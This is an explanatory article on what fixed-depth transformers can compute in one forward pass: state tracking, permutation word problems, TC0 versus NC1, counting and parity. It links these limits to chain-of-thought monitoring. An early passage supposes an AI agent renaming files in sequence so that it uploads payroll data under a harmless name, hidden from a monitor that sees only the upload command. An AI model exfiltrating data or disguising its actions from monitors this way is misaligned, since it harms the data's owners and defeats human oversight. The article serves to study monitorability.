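# State tracking in fixed-depth transformers: what one pass cannot compute, and what that means for oversight

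## What state tracking is and how a transformer computes

The shell game is a simple case of state tracking, the task of working out the current condition of a system from its starting condition and a sequence of updates. A dealer puts a ball under one of five identical cups, swaps the cups two at a time, and asks where the ball is. Suppose the ball starts in position 3 and the dealer swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 4 and 5. The ball moves to 1, stays there for two swaps, moves to 4 and ends at 5. Whether a swap moves the ball, and where, depends on where the earlier swaps left it, so a player who misses one will often point at the wrong cup.

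Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all leading language models, do a fixed number of sequential steps each time they produce a piece of text, but a dealer can keep swapping indefinitely. This limits what a model can work out before it writes anything down. The limit matters for oversight because people can read what a model writes far more easily than they can interpret the numbers inside it.

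### States and updates

In the shell game the state is the position of the ball, and each swap is an update. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general pattern as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the update at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after it, and $f$ is the rule that combines an update with the previous state. They distinguish this from lookup, where the answer already stands somewhere in the text. "Which cups did the dealer swap fourth?" is a lookup question. "Where was the ball after the fourth swap?" is a tracking question, since no entry in the list of swaps contains the answer.

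A small change to a task can remove the need for state tracking. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, built a video version of the shell game and pointed out that it stops being a tracking problem if the cups look different. A player can then note which cup hid the ball, ignore the shuffling, and find that cup in the last frame.

The game also works in plain text. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) gives a version where five variables, A to E, hold an apple, a banana, a cat, a dog and a hat. After "swap A and E" and "swap B and C", they hold the hat, cat, banana, dog and apple. *Debugging code world models* (2026) writes the same puzzle as a program with five variables. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) adds examples of people trading coins and of chess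 games that record only the squares each move starts and ends on, so the reader has to know which piece is on the starting square.

Reading ordinary code requires the same skill. Suppose a program sets x to 5 and y to 8, swaps the two, and copies x into z. At the end z holds 8, but a reader who looked only at the line that sets x would say 5. The reader has to follow the values through the swap because it erases neither of them. A line that overwrites x with a fixed number is easier to handle, because it makes everything that happened to x before irrelevant and the reader can start from the latest such line.

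A file name, like a variable, can refer to different contents at different times. An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, could rename payroll.csv to tmp.csv, then test.csv to payroll.csv, then tmp.csv to test.csv, and then upload test.csv. The three renamings swap the names of the two original files, so the agent would upload the payroll data under a harmless name. Someone who saw only the upload command could not tell.

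### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all of a model's layers, and it produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with two connected stacks of layers. Most current language models use a single stack.

The model first turns every input token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. It helps to imagine one column per token. The vectors then go up through the layers, of which each original stack had six. Each layer does two things in every column. The first is attention, which gathers information from other columns by taking a weighted sum:

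$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector that the layer computes from the output of the layer below in column $j$. For each column $i$, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, and a weight is larger when a vector computed from column $j$ closely matches one computed from column $i$. The condition $j \le i$ means that a column can use information only from itself and earlier columns. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each column's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last column's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

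So during a pass, information moves only up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result computed at layer 20 is available only to layers 21 and above, so layer 5 cannot use it at any token position.

A longer input adds columns to this structure but no layers, so a list of a thousand swaps fills a hundred times as many columns as a list of ten but passes through the same number of layers. The transformer was designed so that all the columns in a layer can be computed at the same time. The recurrent networks that Vaswani and colleagues wanted to replace read one token, update a stored state, and only then read the next, so $n$ tokens take $n$ sequential steps. An attention layer connects all the positions in a constant number of sequential steps, which makes training on parallel hardware much faster. But this design leaves the network without a stored state that it can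 keep updating for as long as the input lasts.

Mozer and colleagues describe what happens if a transformer tries to track a state in the obvious way, one update after another. The new state depends on the old one, so the model has to compute it in a higher layer. The state climbs with every update and eventually reaches the top of the stack. A 60-layer model that handled one swap per layer would run out of layers after 60 swaps. (There are cleverer ways to arrange the work, and one of them appears below.)

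A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. After each token, the software appends it to the input and runs the whole model again, so the information in that token enters at the first layer. The new pass can also use vectors from earlier columns, but each layer reads only from the layer below, so this never moves a result to a lower layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes written text as the only route from later layers to earlier ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats each new token as adding another copy of the network, which takes as input the prompt and everything the previous copies produced. Counted this way, a model with $L$ layers that writes $k$ tokens before its answer can carry out a chain of computation up to $(k+1)L$ layers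 long.

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes before its answer and then reads back. For the shell game, it might be the ball's position after each swap: 1, 1, 1, 4, 5. Each pass then needs only the last position written and the next swap. Without a chain of thought, the model has to process all the swaps in one pass.

### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

Researchers use circuits to describe precisely what a transformer can compute in one pass. Circuits come from complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that run from the inputs through the gates to an output and never loop back. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them lie on the longest path through it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret depth as the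 time the computation would take if every gate had its own processor. Depth therefore measures how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so a method that works for every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The useful question is how depth and size grow with $n$. Size needs a limit, because otherwise a circuit could store a table with the right answer to every possible input. For 300 bits of input, that table would have more entries than atoms in the observable universe. The usual limit is polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

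TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and, in one step, outputs 1 if at least half of them are 1. Constant depth means that the number of layers of gates stays fixed as the input grows. Gates in later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

NC1 allows more depth but weaker gates. Each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of $n$. This is like adding $n$ numbers in pairs. Eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one, which takes three levels. A thousand numbers take ten levels, and a million take only twenty.

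Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but this is unproven. The question matters here because a transformer, like a TC0 circuit, has a fixed number of layers and operations that combine any number of inputs at once. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys proofs that place a forward pass in TC0.

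The choice of gates also clears up an apparent contradiction about length. Counted in layers, a longer input adds no depth at all. Counted in two-input gates it adds a little, since attention sums over all the earlier columns and a sum of $n$ terms needs a tree of about $\log_2 n$ levels. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer in such gates as roughly

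$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the vectors and $S$ is the number of tokens in the input. The brackets mean rounding up. With vectors of 4,000 numbers, going from an input of one token to an input of a billion does not even double the depth. This holds for the standard design, and some models released in 2026, Kimi-K3 among them, depart from it in ways that add depth.

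### Permutations and the word problem

Most of the research on state tracking uses a simplified shell game in which the task is to track every object, not just the one with the ball. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, and doing one permutation after another composes them into a single permutation. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) writes a permutation as a row of digits that gives the new position of each object. For three objects, 213 moves the first object to position 2 and the second to position 1, and leaves the third where it is. The paper also writes sequences with the first permutation on the left, whereas mathematicians often put it on the right.

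Start with the objects A, B and C in that order and apply 213, 132 and 231.

| Permutation | What it does | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A B C |
| 213 | swaps positions 1 and 2 | B A C |
| 132 | swaps positions 2 and 3 | B C A |
| 231 | moves everything one place right, last object to the front | A B C |

Together, the three permutations put everything back where it started. The permutation that changes nothing, here 123, is called the identity. The order matters, since applying 132 first, then 213 and then 231, gives B C A instead.

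One can also get the answer by composing the permutations, without looking at the objects. Applying 213 and then 132 takes position 1 to 2 and then to 3. Position 2 goes to 1 and stays there, and position 3 stays put and then goes to 2, so the two permutations compose to 312. Following 312 with 231 takes position 1 to 3 and back to 1, 2 to 1 and back to 2, and 3 to 2 and back to 3, which is the identity again.

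Unlike the order, the grouping doesn't affect the result. Composing the last two permutations first gives 213, and 213 followed by 213 is also the identity. We can therefore use the cleverer arrangement promised above and compose neighbours in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on up a tree, as with the sums. Eight permutations take three rounds and a thousand take ten. For five objects, each composition is a lookup in a 120-by-120 table, whose size does not depend on the length of the list, so the whole computation fits in NC1. It is much harder to determine whether a fixed number of rounds could be enough for lists of every length.

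The word problem is the task of computing the combined effect of a sequence of updates of any length. The name comes from algebra, where such a sequence is called a word. Strobl and colleagues use a yes-or-no version, where the task is only to decide whether the sequence composes to the identity, as the list in the table does.

The set of all permutations of $k$ objects is called $S_k$. Two objects allow only one swap, so the word problem for $S_2$ comes down to parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Merrill and colleagues compare it to a single light switch. $S_3$ has six permutations and $S_5$ has 120. In $S_5$, for example, 42315 followed by 12534 gives 32514, which turns A B C D E into D B A E C. The half of $S_5$ that an even number of swaps can produce is called $A_5$. Researchers usually use five objects because, as Li and colleagues explain, many other tracking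 tasks can be translated into rearranging five or more objects.

### Monitors and written reasoning

The companies that build and run AI agents are their main overseers, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test the systems before release. No human could read everything that a large number of agents do, so much of the reading is done by a monitor, a model or program that checks an agent's behaviour for errors and misconduct. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that overseers now commonly use a language model to review the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. If the monitor flags something, the system can block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence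 what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says that the company has so far relied partly on chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might be worth reading: a model may tend to write its reasoning out, or it may be unable to do the task otherwise. The next round of training can remove a tendency, but a true inability lasts as long as the architecture stays the same and the task is too long for one pass. Even then, the inability guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text, and a reader may not understand it. A monitor that is also a transformer has the same limit. If it must give its verdict on the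 renamed files in a single token, it has one pass to work out which file the agent uploaded.

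## Proofs about composing permutations in one pass

If TC0 and NC1 are different complexity classes, as most complexity theorists believe, then a transformer cannot track five shuffled cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps in a single forward pass. The proof combines two theorems. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a forward pass can compute only what TC0 circuits can compute, and David Barrington showed that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. If one pass could track the cups, the two classes would therefore be the same. Nobody has proved that one pass is insufficient without assuming that the classes differ.

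### From layers to circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, published in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), assumes a fixed number of layers and O(log n) bits of precision, so for an input of n tokens the model stores each number in at most a constant times log n bits. This is little precision, since twenty bits are enough to number a million positions, but attention needs something like it on long inputs. To average over n tokens, attention must give each a weight of 1/n, and with a fixed number of bits that weight rounds to zero once n is large enough. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed precision reduces what a forward pass can compute to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates.

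The proof builds a circuit for each part of a layer. Most parts have so few input bits that a lookup table can compute them. A calculation on $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, because $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$. A circuit can recognise each possible input with one AND gate and assemble the right output with OR gates, which takes polynomially many gates and only a few levels. Each column's vector has a fixed number of entries with O(log n) bits each, so it has O(log n) bits in total. One table can therefore replace the feed-forward network, and another can compute how closely two columns match. The circuit needs a copy of the matching table for every pair of columns, but the copies run in parallel, so they increase the circuit's size without increasing its depth.

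The circuit computes attention's weighted sum by counting with majority gates, because the sum combines up to n numbers at once, too many for a table. To add 3, 0 and 2, for example, it writes each number as a row of ones (111, nothing and 11) and counts five ones. For each possible total k, it has a majority gate with constant inputs added so that the gate outputs 1 if at least k of its other inputs are 1. The largest k whose gate outputs 1 is the sum. A number with $c \log_2 n$ bits is smaller than $n^c$, so n such numbers need fewer than $n^{c+1}$ ones, which is polynomial in n. Negative numbers and rounding complicate the details, but the depth stays constant.

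Each layer thus becomes a circuit whose depth D does not depend on the prompt length n, so L layers make a circuit of depth DL.

More precision does not change the conclusion. David Chiang showed that TC0 circuits can add or multiply a whole list of numbers, and approximate exponentials, even if the number of bits grows polynomially with n. He used this to place high-precision transformers in TC0 as well. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on his results. Conversely, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 proof by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may also grow polynomially longer with the input. Real models use vectors of the same length for every input, so they may be weaker than TC0 circuits.

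### How five cups can do logic

Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem for S5 is NC1-complete. This means that the problem is in NC1, as composing neighbours in pairs already shows, and that a very simple translation turns every other problem in NC1 into it. The translation converts a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a list of permutations, and the positions of the cups after those permutations give the circuit's output.

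The trick uses five-cycles, which are permutations that send all five positions round a single loop. Take these two:

- $a$ = 23451, which moves 1→2→3→4→5→1
- $b$ = 31524, which moves 1→3→5→4→2→1

Write $a^{-1}$ and $b^{-1}$ for the permutations that undo them, which are 51234 and 24153. Now let x and y be two inputs, each true or false, and make a list with four entries:

$$a \text{ if } x, \quad b \text{ if } y, \quad a^{-1} \text{ if } x, \quad b^{-1} \text{ if } y$$

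An entry whose input is false doesn't move the cups. If x is false, only $b$ and $b^{-1}$ remain, and they cancel. If y is false, $a$ and $a^{-1}$ cancel in the same way. If both are true, all four permutations apply, and we can follow each cup by hand.

| Starting position | After $a$ | After $b$ | After $a^{-1}$ | After $b^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
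| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The result is 35214, which is another five-cycle (1→3→2→5→4→1). The list therefore computes x AND y, producing a five-cycle if both inputs are true and the identity otherwise. This works only because the order of $a$ and $b$ matters. If swapping them made no difference, the four permutations would cancel even when both inputs were true.

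NOT is easier. Suppose a list produces some five-cycle $c$ when a statement is true and the identity when it is false. If we add $c^{-1}$ at the end, the list produces the identity when the statement is true and the five-cycle $c^{-1}$ when it is false. We can merge $c^{-1}$ into the last permutation, so the list stays the same length. OR follows from AND and NOT, since "x or y" means the same as "not (not x and not y)".

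To evaluate a larger formula, we replace each single permutation with a list of permutations. Renumbering the positions turns any five-cycle into any other, so a list that composes to $c$ when its formula is true can be changed into one that composes to $a$, $b$ or either of their inverses instead. The list for an AND of two smaller formulas consists of the left formula's list, the right formula's list, and then both again with the inverse five-cycles. If each of these four lists has length $\ell$, the combined list has length $4\ell$.

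The length thus grows at most fourfold with each level of gates. A single input takes one permutation, one AND gate takes four, two levels take 16, and ten levels take 1,048,576. This sounds ruinous, but NC1 circuits are shallow. If the depth is $k \log_2 n$, the list has length

$$4^{k \log_2 n} = n^{2k}$$

which is polynomial in n. Each entry in the list depends on only one input, so the translation itself needs almost no depth. A TC0 circuit that solved the word problem for S5 could therefore solve everything in NC1.

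Asking about only one cup doesn't make the problem easier. In the example, a ball that starts in position 1 ends in position 3 if both inputs are true and in position 1 otherwise, so its final position gives the answer. Merrill and colleagues use this one-object version to show that their chess task, where the record gives only squares, is NC1-complete too. They translate each permutation into a fixed series of moves that rearranges five pieces. The proof also works for A5, because a five-cycle takes four swaps, an even number.

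The trick fails with fewer than five cups. For three cups, the sequence $a, b, a^{-1}, b^{-1}$ always produces either the identity or a rotation of all three, whatever permutations we choose for $a$ and $b$. Rotations give the same result in either order, so the next level of nesting always produces the identity. For four cups this happens one level later. With five cups we can avoid it at every level, because two five-cycles can produce a third. Algebraists call a group of permutations soluble if repeating this construction always ends at the identity. $S_3$ and $S_4$ are soluble, and $S_5$ and $A_5$ are not.

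Suppose a fixed-depth transformer could solve the word problem for S5 at every length in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would turn it into a family of TC0 circuits, and Barrington's translation would let those circuits solve every problem in NC1. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no choice of training data or weights can produce such a transformer.

One might hope that the errors would be rare, since the conclusion so far is only that the model fails on some lists. They would not be, thanks to a trick that cryptographers call Kilian randomisation. Take any list $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$, choose random permutations $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and replace the list with

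$$g_1 r_1, \quad r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2, \quad \dots, \quad r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n$$

The new list is completely random. Its neighbouring $r$'s cancel, so it composes to the original answer followed by $r_n$, which is easy to undo. Given a circuit that is right on 60% of random lists, we could randomize a hard list in many ways, run the circuit on every version and take a majority vote of the recovered answers. The vote would almost always be right. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can get 60% of random lists right at every length.

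### Four levels of state tracking

Much everyday state tracking is easier than tracking how five objects are rearranged. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks with finitely many states into four levels. It relies on Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that any system with finitely many states can be built from a few kinds of simple components, stacked so that each can respond to those below it.

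| Level | Example in code | Hardest component | Technical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | a switch that stays on once it is on | r-trivial |
| Overwrite by value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | a memory cell that keeps the latest value | aperiodic |
| Update from its own value | `x = (x + 5) % 12` | a counter that wraps round | soluble |
| Swap by reference | `x, y = y, x` | a group such as $A_5$ | general finite |

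Each level includes the easier ones. Parity is in the third level because it is a counter that wraps around at two. Tracking swaps reaches the fourth level only if there are at least five items to rearrange.

What a transformer can compute depends on its precision and its type of attention. In softmax attention, the standard kind, every earlier token gets some weight. Theorists also study averaging hard attention, a simplified model in which a column divides its attention equally among the best matches and ignores everything else. The paper combines its own proofs with earlier ones to classify four kinds of transformer by what they can compute.

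| Attention | Precision | What one pass can track at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | fixed | write-once updates only |
| Softmax | fixed, except inside the attention sum | some overwriting, but not all |
| Softmax | O(log n) bits | nothing beyond the soluble level if TC0 ≠ NC1; whether it covers that whole level is unknown |
| Averaging hard attention | O(log n) bits | everything soluble, and nothing more if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

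The constructions for averaging hard attention show why precision matters. To find the current value of an overwritten variable, a column has to attend to the most recent write. One layer can do this by giving later positions higher scores, but the model needs about log n bits of precision to tell n positions apart. For a counter, attention can compute the fraction of earlier tokens that were increments. The model then has to recover the exact count and find the remainder after division. The paper gives an eight-layer construction for any counter that wraps round at a prime number.

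A more complicated system needs a stack of such blocks, and the number of blocks depends on the system, not on the length of the input. The permutations of four objects break down into four counters that wrap round at 2, 3, 2 and 2, so four eight-layer blocks, or 32 layers, are enough. In this idealised model, the shell game with four cups can therefore be solved exactly in one pass for lists of any length, but the game with five cups cannot, unless TC0 = NC1.

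Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so the lower-precision rows may describe them better on very long inputs. The exact boundary depends on how the hardware adds and rounds, and some ways of adding let fixed-precision softmax attention handle a little overwriting as well. Researchers also think the second row captures the tasks on which trained transformers stay correct on inputs longer than those seen in training. If they are right, a transformer may fail to generalise to longer inputs on some plain overwriting tasks, which are well below the level of complexity where the difference between TC0 and NC1 matters.

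### Is TC0 really different from NC1?

Several long-standing beliefs in complexity theory proved false in late 2026, so wide agreement among researchers is weaker evidence for a conjecture than it used to be. In October, OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that researchers studied the hypothesis because so many other hardness results followed from it. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that it was 2.

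TC0 ≠ NC1 was still neither proved nor disproved in late November 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), from June, calls the lack of superpolynomial lower bounds for TC0 a central open problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, has no entry on the question. *All reports in year 2026* (2026), which lists papers posted to the complexity theory archive ECCC up to 21 November, has no October or November title on it either. The paper on the four levels, also from November, still treats TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption.

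The recent result closest in spirit is Anthropic's November proof that VP ≠ VNP. It shows that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute a polynomial called the permanent. But such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and Lance Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

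It is striking how little anyone can prove about TC0. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems that its maintainer checked in August 2026, gives the best known bound for constant-depth circuits with threshold gates, which compare a weighted vote with a cutoff. A circuit of depth d that computes parity on n inputs needs roughly

$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}, \quad c \approx 2.41$$

wires. At depth 10 this is about $n^{1.00015}$. For a million inputs, and ignoring constant factors, it comes to 0.2% more than one wire per input.

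A modest improvement would settle the question. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed in 2010 that it would be enough to prove that circuits of every constant depth need at least $n^{1.01}$ wires to evaluate Boolean formulas. Any fixed exponent above 1 would do, as long as it is the same for every depth. Evaluating Boolean formulas is NC1-complete, as is tracking five cups.

One reason for the lack of progress is the natural proofs barrier. Many proofs that a function needs large circuits also provide an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random functions. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed functions that TC0 circuits can compute but that no efficient test can distinguish from random functions, under standard cryptographic assumptions. If those assumptions hold, a proof of this type cannot show that a function is outside TC0.

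A proof that the classes differ would make the limit on S5 unconditional, and after the events of that autumn, it might come soon. Aaronson now expects even a proof of P ≠ NP before long. If the classes were instead proved equal, there would be a way to compose any list of permutations in a fixed number of rounds, which would remove the theoretical case against tracking five cups in one pass. But a transformer might still need impractically long vectors to use the method, and training might not find it.

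### Short lists and extra layers

Even if TC0 ≠ NC1, the theorem rules out only a transformer that can compose lists of every length. It is consistent with a transformer that handles every list of up to a million permutations and fails on longer ones. Real models have a maximum input length, so the proof doesn't rule out a particular model succeeding on every input it can accept.

Merrill and Sabharwal returned to this gap in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) and let the number of layers grow with the input length $n$. They proved that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough for every state-tracking task with finitely many states, including S5. A model can reach this depth by repeating the same small block of layers about $\log_2 n$ times.

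Composing neighbours in pairs works even though each column can read only from earlier ones. With eight permutations, one per column, columns 2, 4, 6 and 8 each start by composing their own permutation with the one before it. In the second round, column 8 combines its result with column 6's to cover permutations 5 to 8, and column 4 combines its result with column 2's to cover 1 to 4. In the third round, column 8 combines its result with column 4's and covers all eight. Each further round doubles the number of permutations the model can compose.

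So a model with a fixed number of layers could in principle handle lists whose length is exponential in its depth. If each round took four layers, a 60-layer model could compose 32,768 permutations in 15 rounds. At one permutation per layer, it could compose only 60. If such a model fails on a list of 50 swaps, the difference between TC0 and NC1 does not explain the failure. The model may never have learned to compose permutations in pairs, or may make mistakes when it does. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the theorem implies that a limit exists for every fixed number of layers, but only experiments can show where that limit lies for a given model.

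### A bound that needs no assumption

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu's *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024) proved a limit on multi-layer transformers without assuming anything about TC0 and NC1. The task is a chain of lookups through L tables, where the answer from each table is the entry to look up in the next. For example, the prompt might contain tables that match people to towns, towns to rivers, and rivers to seas, and the question might be which sea a given person's chain ends at.

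For any constant L, a transformer with L layers in which no position can read later ones, as in language models, needs a width of at least some fixed positive power of n to follow a chain of L lookups. Width means the number of attention heads times the length of the vectors times the bits per number. One extra layer makes the task exponentially easier. The proof divides the prompt among several parties, treats each layer as a round of messages from earlier parties to later ones, and shows that narrow messages cannot carry enough information in L rounds. The power of n shrinks quickly as L grows, so for a model with dozens of layers the bound does not show that the widths in use are too small.

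This result doesn't apply to the shell game. A chain of lookups has a fixed number of steps, L, and tables that grow with the input, whereas the word problem for S5 has only five objects and a growing number of steps. The proof method doesn't carry over either. A party that holds a million permutations can compose them and send the others the result, which is one of only 120 possibilities, in seven bits, so small messages are enough.

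Transformers with polynomially long vectors can compute everything in TC0, so an unconditional proof that none of fixed depth can solve S5 would separate TC0 from NC1, which would be a breakthrough in itself. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* describes the same obstacle for plain feed-forward networks, in which a few units can imitate a threshold gate. Chen, Peng and Wu avoided this obstacle partly because their transformers read only backwards. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, similar bounds for transformers in which every column can read every other would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which current techniques cannot prove.

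## Proofs and experiments on counting and parity

Counting is easier than tracking five cups. TC0 circuits can count, so the theorem about permutations does not rule it out, whether or not TC0 = NC1. Transformers still find some counting tasks very hard and others easy. Given a list of ones and zeros, one can ask:

- Are more than half of the entries ones? This is the majority task.
- Exactly how many ones are there?
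- Is the number of ones odd or even? This is parity, the light switch from earlier.

An exact count is enough to answer all three questions, but a model that answers one of the other two correctly may be unable to count. Models also fail differently on each task.

### Attention computes fractions

If a column gives each of n entries the same attention weight, and k of the entries are ones, the weighted sum is

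$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j = \frac{k}{n}$$

For the majority task, the model only has to compare this fraction with one half. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that one layer with a single attention head is enough.

Suppose the entries are random. In a list of 10, the number of ones typically differs from 5 by one or two, so the fraction of ones might be 0.6. In a list of 1,000, it typically differs from 500 by about 16, so the fraction might be 0.516, which is closer to the cutoff of one half but still fairly easy to tell from it. An exact count requires much finer distinctions. Changing a zero to a one raises the fraction by 0.1 in the short list but by only 0.001 in the long one. For parity, the answer also has to flip at every such step.

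Rounding can erase the steps. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 0.5 is about 0.504, so 500/1,000 and 501/1,000 are stored as the same value. A model that used this format throughout would have to spread the count over several numbers.

A fraction also doesn't determine a count, since 6 out of 10 and 600 out of 1,000 are both 0.6. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer that averages without position information gives the same output for a list as for two copies of it in a row. To get the count k from the fraction k/n, the model also needs the list's length n.

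Changing a model's numerical precision can reverse which of two counting tasks it can do. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have no position information. With exact arithmetic, such a model can tell whether a text has more a's than b's but not whether it has exactly five a's. With a fixed number of bits, it can do the second task but not the first. Rounded sums stop growing after enough terms, so the model can count up to some cap but cannot compare two large numbers.

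### Hahn's two results on parity

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity at every length. In this simplified model, each attention head reads only the column with the highest score. Hahn showed that one can always fix a small share of the entries so that they capture the attention of nearly every head. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining entries, however long the list is. On a long enough list, some remaining entry therefore has no effect on the output, although flipping it changes the parity. The proof makes no assumption about precision.

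Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention. Changing one entry changes only one of the n terms in each average, so the vector that produces the answer moves by at most a constant divided by n. The same change turns an odd list into an even one, so the model must give nearly the same probability of "odd" to both, and its confidence approaches 50% as the lists get longer. The proof holds only if every part of the network is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in its input causes at most a proportionally small change in its output.

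A model can be accurate with low confidence. If it gives the right answer a probability of 50.0001% every time and the software picks the more likely option, the model is always right.

### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of such a model by hand, using two layers and vectors with only nine entries.

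1. The first attention layer computes k/n. It also computes 1/n, by averaging a marker that appears only at the start of the list.
2. Every column i has i/n as part of its position code. The feed-forward network compares this with k/n and marks the column where i = k. If the list has six ones, it marks column 6.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd columns and another gives more weight to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked column is odd and negative if it is even.

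The model was right on every list tested, at lengths up to 1,000, but its confidence was low, as Hahn predicted. With 1,000 columns, the number that decides the answer is at most 0.000002 away from zero, so the model gives the right answer a probability of about 50.00005%.

Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can remove the problem by magnifying the tiny difference. This works at every length only if there is no upper limit on the rescaling. In practice, implementations add a small constant (usually called ε) to prevent division by zero, which also limits how much the difference can be magnified.

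The construction also assumes exact arithmetic, lets every column read every other, and uses a position code that depends on the length of the list. Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed the less realistic of these requirements with a four-layer softmax-attention transformer that works when columns can read only backwards, needs no layer normalisation, and has position codes that do not depend on the length. This does not contradict Hahn's impossibility proof, which covers only hard attention.

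### Sensitivity

Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity, but when they trained models of the same size from scratch, none learned it under any of the many settings they tried. Strobl and colleagues mention an earlier failure on lists of only 2 to 50 entries.

The best explanation so far is based on sensitivity. The sensitivity of a task on a particular list x is the number of entries that would change the answer if flipped, written $s_x(f)$. Average sensitivity is the mean over all lists of length n:

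$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s_x(f)$$

The average sensitivity of parity is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because a single flip changes the answer only when the list is almost balanced. At n = 1,000, it is 1,000 for parity and about 25 for majority. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer can have average sensitivity much above $\sqrt{n}$, so parity requires at least two layers.

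Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that deeper transformers can be this sensitive only if their weights are set very precisely. They represent the two possible answers as 1 and −1 and shift all the weights by a tiny random amount. However small the shift, the mean squared change in the output is at least roughly as(f)/n on long enough lists. This bound is 1 for parity, the same change as replacing every answer with 0, but it approaches 0 for majority as lists get longer.

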